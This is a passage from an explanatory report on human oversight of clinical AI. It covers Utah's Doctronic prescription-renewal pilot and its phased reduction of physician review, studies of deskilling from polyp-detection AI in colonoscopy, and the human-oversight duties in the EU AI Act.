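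Software could also highlight the passages where the model's confidence is lowest, so that doctors focus where errors are most likely. But a model may assign high confidence to a wrong expansion of "CP". Highlighting some passages may also lead doctors to read the rest less carefully, much as PRAIM's "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful.

None of this helps a doctor who has no time to read. A hospital that introduces AI drafts to save time may be tempted to have doctors see more patients in the time saved, which would leave them no time to check the drafts. It could instead measure how long careful review takes in a sample of cases, including reading the record, and set aside that much time in the schedule. If careful review takes as long as writing, as it did for the referral letters in Kyoto, the hospital should keep the drafts only where they improve the document.

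Hospitals also need to know what their reviewers miss. Yesil recommends comparing the model's original drafts with the signed versions to find errors that persist. The comparison shows which text doctors left unchanged, but not whether it was correct, so somebody would also have to check a sample against the records. That check could show, for example, that the model gets the same abbreviation wrong every week.

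## Utah's prescription renewals: from approval beforehand to review afterwards

A doctor who skims an AI's draft can still stop it before it reaches the patient. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, has built an AI system that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Utah has agreed to let the company phase out doctors' approval beforehand. At first, doctors approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later they are to review renewals that have already gone out, and eventually only a sample of them.

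Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to temporarily suspend state rules for one company if the relevant regulator agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing had all signed it by 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

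### How a renewal works

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He opens a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity. He then photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. If it can't, the process stops and he gets an email address for technical support. The software then searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician.

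The AI then interviews him. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and what side effects he has had. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether he has had the blood tests he needs. It can then renew the drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer him to a physician. It can renew only drugs on a list of about 190, and it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

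The AI must refer a case when the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication. The man can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacy receives the renewal labeled as the work of an AI system, and the pharmacist can send it to a Doctronic physician if she has concerns.

These rights become more important as physicians withdraw, because the pharmacist is then the last professional to see the renewal before the man takes the pills. But she usually works from his prescriptions, without his blood tests. The office writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so she gets the authority to intervene but no extra time to do it. The man will ask for a physician only if he suspects something is wrong.

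The AI also lacks much of what the man's own doctor would know. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office contrasts Surescripts, a "fill record", with a full medical record, a "clinical narrative". The full record might show that his kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. The AI can ask him about these things, but it depends on his answers.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain these records or hold a telehealth visit, but recommended against it. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the office feared that a strict rule would exclude the people the service might help most. It proposed instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason when they decline.

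The office also points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's permission. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic's system handles.

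### The three phases

Under the agreement, a Utah physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases and a yearly review of the whole system. Physicians therefore move from a human-in-the-loop role to a human-on-the-loop role. The agreement requires review of every renewal in the second phase, although some press accounts describe a 10 per cent sample.

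The office has since lengthened phase one, in which physicians check prescriptions in advance. At first, Doctronic could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two for each drug on the list. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. Even so, most prescriptions in a group may be for a few common drugs, so a rarely used drug could advance after only a handful of checks.

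Utah has set more exact terms for other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants (Utah Department of Commerce). In October 2026 the state approved its first AI that can write an initial prescription, Nolla Health's system for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
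|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions of acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | One physician, 250 prescriptions per medication group | One physician, 250 requests | Two physicians, hundreds of cases |
| Review of cases after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
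| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stop |

Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office therefore has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### The first results

In May 2026 the office published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician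 had agreed with the AI on 97 per cent of the recommended renewals.

Physicians considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious. The office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. The first reviewer would approve about 655 of the 720 and question 65. The second would approve about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician would approve on the information the AI had gathered. About 87 of the 280 referrals would be unnecessary.

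The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second look could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second reviewers had read every case and had also approved 91 per cent, both physicians would have approved about 85 per cent of the AI's renewals (91 + 91 − 97) and both would have rejected about 3 per cent. They would therefore have agreed with each other in about 88 per cent of cases, close to the 91 per cent in which the first reviewer agreed with the AI. This fits the office's statement to the medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

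The reviewers worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's own physicians therefore produced the evidence that could exempt its product from their review. The office has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small.

An independent physician who read the same files would still miss anything the AI had failed to collect, such as kidney disease that the man taking lisinopril forgot to mention. To find such cases, somebody would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

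Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Some of the 87 unnecessary referrals would then become quick renewals, but so might some of the 193 justified ones. The earlier reviews would also be weaker evidence about the system, because physicians would have checked a more cautious version of it. The agreement's three phases do not include a return to phase one after such a change. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

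### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. They argued that every refill requires a new judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgment may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

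The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that the final agreement included many of their suggestions. They said they could cancel the pilot at any time but saw no need to while a physician was reviewing every refill. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

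That reply is a good defence of phase one but a weaker defence of the later phases, because the plan removes the safeguard it relies on. The officials did say that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before each step.

The board answered the procedural complaint on 21 May, when the members present, including two who had not signed the letter, voted unanimously to ratify it (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). According to the minutes for 18 June, one member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this and had passed over whether to do it at all. Mark Sendak, who helped build Sepsis Watch, told the same meeting that front-line clinicians should work on these problems themselves. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

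Consulting the board earlier might have changed the list of drugs. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several of them, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The office has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Experts could see the danger of flecainide from the list alone, before any patient received a wrong renewal.

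The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and that evaluators should also look for significant problems the AI misses. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supported suspension, warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

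Another worry is who is responsible for errors. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but from phase two the physician may not have seen it, because the office also accepts approval through a protocol that physicians have set for the AI. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, though Mello told Marketplace in June 2026 that the courts had not yet decided whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

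### What 250 cases and a monthly sample can detect

About three months after launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in every case where its physicians and the AI disagreed. These findings are encouraging, but a small number of cases can't rule out a rare harm.

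Suppose that physicians follow 250 renewals and none causes serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, and each case is independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.012.

So the true rate could still be as high as about 12 serious harms per 1,000 renewals. It is probably far lower for drugs that patients have already been taking for years, but 250 cases are too few to show that. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without serious harm.

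The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harm. A patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal may go to a hospital where nobody has heard of Doctronic, and the agreement only requires the company to report harms it becomes aware of.

In phase three, the difficulty is that most renewals go unread. Suppose Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 1 in 200 is wrong. That makes about five wrong renewals. Physicians review 5 per cent of the total, or 50. The chance that their sample contains at least one error is

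1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

In nearly four months out of five, the reviewers would have no error to find. With a 10 per cent sample, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 39 per cent. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see, which doctors checking drafted messages did not. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 falls to about 12 per cent.

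Over a year, the reviewers would read 600 renewals, with a 95 per cent chance that at least one contained an error. By then, about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

Physicians could find more errors by reviewing cases where errors are likely. If four-fifths of the errors fell in one-fifth of the renewals, such as those for patients on several drugs, the error rate in that fifth would be 2 per cent. A sample of 50 from that group would contain at least one error 64 per cent of the time. Some reviews should still be random, so that physicians can also find errors where they don't expect them.

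The agreement also provides for automatic monitoring by a language model, which checks every interaction, including those that physicians don't read. This may catch an interview that skipped a question, but not an illness that the patient never mentioned.

### What review afterwards can do

Phase two should produce a much better estimate of the error rate than phase one. If physicians found five wrong renewals among 1,000, the true rate would probably be between about 2 and 12 per 1,000. The office could then stop the pilot, which it may do at any time and for any reason. Alternatively, Doctronic could fix the fault for later patients, for instance by adding a question to the interview.

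When a review after the renewal reveals a fault, the patient has already received the drug. For example, a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, might have started taking ibuprofen every day for her back. The combination raises her risk of serious bleeding. If the AI fails to ask about painkillers, a physician in phase one can hold the renewal and call her. In phase two, a physician who reads the case two days later can still call, and may spare her most of a 90-day supply, but can't undo a bleed that has already begun. In phase three, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no physician will read her case.

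For drugs like apixaban, the office has proposed asking patients about bleeding, painkillers and planned surgery before each refill and referring any "yes" to a physician. It also wants a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These rules would keep a person involved before the riskiest renewals are issued, even after Doctronic had moved to reviewing only a sample.

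Advancing one medication group at a time allows a similar distinction, because allergy tablets could move to later review while blood thinners stay under prior approval. However, the threshold is the same for every group, at 250 prescriptions. A possible harm rate of 1.2 per cent may be tolerable if the harm is a few days of sneezing, but not if it is a bleed in the brain. The office says its principle is to demand more evidence when a wrong answer would do more damage and be harder to undo. That principle would justify a much higher threshold for blood thinners.

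Prior approval can harm patients too, if they run out of medicine while waiting for a physician. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though only part of that comes from trouble getting a refill. Whether dropping prior approval would help depends on how much time it saves. The agreement lists the time from request to pharmacy as a benchmark only for phase three, when prior approval will have ended. Doctronic should measure it in phase one as well, so that the office can compare times with and without prior approval.

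### The end of the first year

Doctronic was still in phase one in May 2026, seven months after signing. In late October, the office's list of changes to the agreement included no move to phase two for any medication group. The original 12-month term ended that month. The company could ask for an extension of up to 12 months, but the office said it had yet to decide on any continuation. It also reported no findings from the independent review.

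In early October, Utah added three pilots to the programme, covering acne prescriptions, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state would also bring in outside evaluators to vet new proposals, and that independent auditors would examine decision logs from the acne and pelvic floor pilots.

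Nolla's acne system has to diagnose the patient as well as prescribe, which is harder than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen, so its limits are strict. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

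## Colonoscopy in Poland: what regular AI use may do to doctors' own skill

Utah's plan relies on physicians still recognising a bad renewal as they check fewer of them. A clinician can correct a system's mistakes only if she can still do the task without it, and regular use of the system may weaken that ability. Researchers have looked for this deskilling mainly in colonoscopy, where hospitals already count how often doctors find abnormalities.

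During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. She is looking mainly for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, so that she can remove them. The camera produces 25 to 30 images a second, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. Polyp-detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The doctor decides whether to look closer. She also controls what the camera shows, and the software can't mark a polyp behind a fold that she never brought into view.

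The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of more than 30,000 people in which AI raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35 to 16 per cent. Detection of advanced growths, which are the closest to becoming cancer, rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent.

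### Before and after the AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection AI in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

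The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

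On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was better than on AI-free days in the same months but no better than before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

### What else changed in those months

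The study had no comparison centres without AI, and much else was changing. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the period after AI was introduced, up from 795 in the period before. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have hurried. Either would have lowered detection with and without AI, which fits the 25.3 per cent detection rate with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

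The researchers respond to concerns about the mix of patients by pointing to their statistical adjustment. They also note that the later group had a larger share of men, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

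A few doctors also had a large influence on the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, with the women accounting for 26 of those. The women's high starting rate may have been partly luck that didn't last. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates.

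Doctors' skills might have drifted even without AI, but Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced endoscopists are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to believe that AI eroded decades of skill in the same period. A change in attention seems more likely. A doctor used to waiting for a box may search less actively when no box will appear. The researchers also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they were using it.

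The journal printed several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and said that the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result but relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

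| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that if AI makes doctors less attentive rather than less able, the effect could fade once they stop using it. Yuichi Mori, an endoscopist at the University of Oslo, worked on both studies.

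*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) has a design closer to that of the Polish study. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers followed detection with and without it for three years, comparing 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with a rate of 25 per cent or more improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital, that the team included developers of the AI, and that none of the doctors were beginners. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

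*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and also found more of the larger adenomas in that group. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the study did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may instead have ended up in the group without AI, despite the matching.

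The letter also casts doubt on the detection rate as a measure. The rate probably predicts later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If software raises it by pointing out tiny adenomas, a hospital's rate could rise while its doctors become less thorough.

These studies do not prove that regular AI use causes lasting deskilling. Doctors' performance may still drop temporarily on days without AI, which would matter to the patients they see on those days.

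### Does the unaided skill still matter?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of automated systems, warned in 1983 that experienced operators who only monitor a process may become inexperienced ones. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* quotes her to argue for designs that keep people practising.

The pooled trial figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. Out of 1,000 adenomas, a doctor working alone misses 350. With AI, she finds about 190 of those and misses 160. Suppose her own detection then falls by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland. Alone, she would now miss 480. If AI still helps her find the same share of what she would have missed, she would miss about 220 with it. That is still fewer than the 350 she originally missed alone, but the loss of skill means she misses about 60 more adenomas with AI and 130 more without it.

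Van de Sande and colleagues think "skill reallocation" describes the change better than "deskilling". A doctor who can rely on the AI's boxes may spend her attention on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to remove. This becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills she needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, makes a related point in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but the newer techniques were eventually able to handle many of those complications too.

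The same may eventually happen to polyp detection, but it has not yet. Pooled analyses disagree on whether AI helps doctors find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and are easy to overlook. Current devices also do not warn doctors who withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the lining unseen, according to a letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov published alongside van de Sande's, so doctors must still catch these mistakes themselves.

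### Doctors who never learn the skill

The physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a trainee fails to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a clinician picks up the AI's errors, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that this can happen at any stage of a career.

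An experienced doctor who has become inattentive may recover with practice, but a doctor who never learned the skill would have to learn it from the start. Her lack of skill may also go unnoticed, because her results look normal while the AI is on. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares her to someone who learns to drive with the autopilot always on, and argues that oversight becomes fragile when junior doctors can't detect flawed assumptions.

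The Norwegian trial has the most relevant evidence on less experienced doctors. AI clearly helped them while it was on, but the trial did not show that they kept the gain, so the software seems to have assisted them more than it taught them. It did not measurably harm their skill either. However, all seven had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and three did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. Their later colonoscopies also came about 17 months after their early ones on average, long enough for ordinary learning to mask a loss. To detect never-skilling, researchers would have to train some beginners with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

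Without such a trial, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), makes no recommendation on when in training to introduce AI. It does say that doctors need basic competence before using AI.

### What airlines learned

Aviation met these problems decades earlier. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), an npj Digital Medicine article by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes how automation made flying safer but left some pilots unable to fly confidently by hand. One senior pilot called them "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated course on their displays. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to hold their speed as they approached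 San Francisco, without realising they had set it wrongly. The aircraft slowed too much to stay in the air and crashed.

Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is light. European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

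Ong and colleagues propose similar rules for medicine. Clinicians would do at least a set amount of work without AI, and hospitals would use those cases to track their unaided performance. Staff would train in simulations where the AI fails, and occasional unannounced breaks in AI access would test whether they can manage without it. Trainees might have to reach basic competence before using AI in clinical care.

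The comparison has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients are not standardised as aircraft are, and aviation has stronger central institutions to enforce its rules. A pilot can also practise a failed landing in a simulator without hurting anyone, while a colonoscopy without AI involves a real patient. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points, a hospital that switches it off for 200 of its 2,000 colonoscopies a year would fail to find an adenoma in about 16 patients who had one. The true number may be much lower, because many studies of AI in everyday practice have found no increase in detection.

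### Safeguards nobody has tested

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring the detection rate before, during and after a hospital introduces AI, possibly including a period without AI to see what doctors can do alone. This could work for a large department but is slow for one doctor. Reliably detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent takes roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after. A doctor who does 400 a year would need two years for each set. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist did about 42 before and 34 after.

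Regular work without AI is the most popular proposal, but the Polish results give reason to doubt that it is enough. The endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the months when their detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

The doctors may have lacked feedback. A doctor who overlooks a polyp on an AI-free day usually never finds out, so she has no reason to search harder the next time. She could practice by marking polyps on recorded videos and then checking which ones she had missed. This would put no patient at risk, but it would only train her to spot polyps, not to handle the camera.

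No trial has yet shown that any of these measures preserves clinicians' skill. The Norwegian study comes closest because it followed doctors after they stopped using AI, but it had no comparison group that kept using it, and it found no clear loss of skill that the break could have reversed. A direct test would randomly assign doctors who use AI every day either to continue as usual or to add regular unaided practice with feedback, then compare how well the two groups perform without AI.

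## What laws and regulators ask of the clinician in the loop

Clinicians' ability to work without AI may soon matter legally as well as medically. Under the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and EU lawmakers may exempt them before it does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, leaves some software unregulated partly because a clinician can check its advice.

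### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In medicine the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic. *Article 14*, on human oversight, has five paragraphs in the European Commission's online copy of the text as it stood in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Many experiments have shown automation bias, so a provider can reasonably foresee that a busy doctor might approve recommendations without reading them.

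Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the system, where that is technically feasible, or specify one for the hospital to carry out. For example, the provider of a sepsis program could build in a warning that the patient's drug list is empty, and instruct the hospital to have a nurse confirm the list. The Act allows either kind of measure or both, so a provider may be able to leave much of the work to the hospital.

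Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

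The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest of these. Neither Vicente and Matute's warnings nor the AI course in Pakistan reliably kept people from following bad advice.

The power to override is more useful, but it depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Stopping a system can also be dangerous. For a self-adjusting insulin pump, the safe fallback may be a fixed dose rather than no insulin.

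Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The article has no such rule for medicine, although many European breast screening programmes already have two readers examine each mammogram.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these rules to software that reads prostate MRI scans and can rule out some patients by itself. The software sends uncertain scans to a radiologist, but users must also be able to override it and send a scan to the radiologist themselves, for instance when the image is poor, and should record why. Someone has to look at a scan to notice that the image is poor, so a hospital that buys the software to give radiologists fewer scans to read must decide who will look at the others.

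### The hospital's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that deploys an AI system to choose competent overseers, support them, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

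These duties cover several of the problems a doctor can't see in a single output. A hospital that monitors results could notice drift, and one that checks its input data could find mismatches like those Duke corrected before launching Sepsis Watch.

Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources and doesn't mention time. The "necessary support" for overseers could include time, but the Act doesn't limit how many outputs one person may review. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the software makes four recommendations for each. Reviewing each recommendation for three minutes would take her four hours.

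### When the EU rules will apply

The law firm Taylor Wessing says most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale. The high-risk requirements for these devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on a separate high-risk list, which includes emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027.

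Some devices will be exempt from the rules even after August 2028. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if drift has made it less accurate and it needs redesigning. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to systems in many public hospitals.

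The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. The stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate those in product law. Article 14 seems a poor candidate for such limits, because the prostate study found no specific human-oversight requirement in the Medical Device Regulation, only a call for safety mechanisms that might imply an override.

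A separate proposal would go much further by moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act whose products are not directly subject to the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission could apply particular requirements to devices through later legislation, but unless it restored Article 14, the EU would have no detailed duty of human oversight for most medical AI. The 2028 date stands for now. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

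### The human warranty

The World Health Organization (WHO) proposed earlier human involvement in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. Under what it calls a "human warranty", patients and clinicians help evaluate an AI system during development and deployment, and people supervise it at points upstream and downstream of the algorithm. Upstream, clinicians might check whether the training data record a disease correctly. Downstream, a panel of doctors and patients might regularly examine a sample of the system's decisions and ask the developers to correct recurring faults.

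France's bioethics law of August 2021 turned part of human oversight, known there as *garantie humaine*, into legal duties. Designers of a machine-learning device must make its workings explainable to users. A clinician who uses one must ensure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the results. Clinicians must also have access to those results and to the patient data that the device used.

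The French duties are narrower than the WHO's idea. French law does not require that clinicians help choose the training data or that a panel examine past decisions. A hospital could comply by explaining the device to its doctors and having them tell each patient about it. Still, a patient who hears what the device found may mention something the software did not have, such as a symptom or drug missing from the record.

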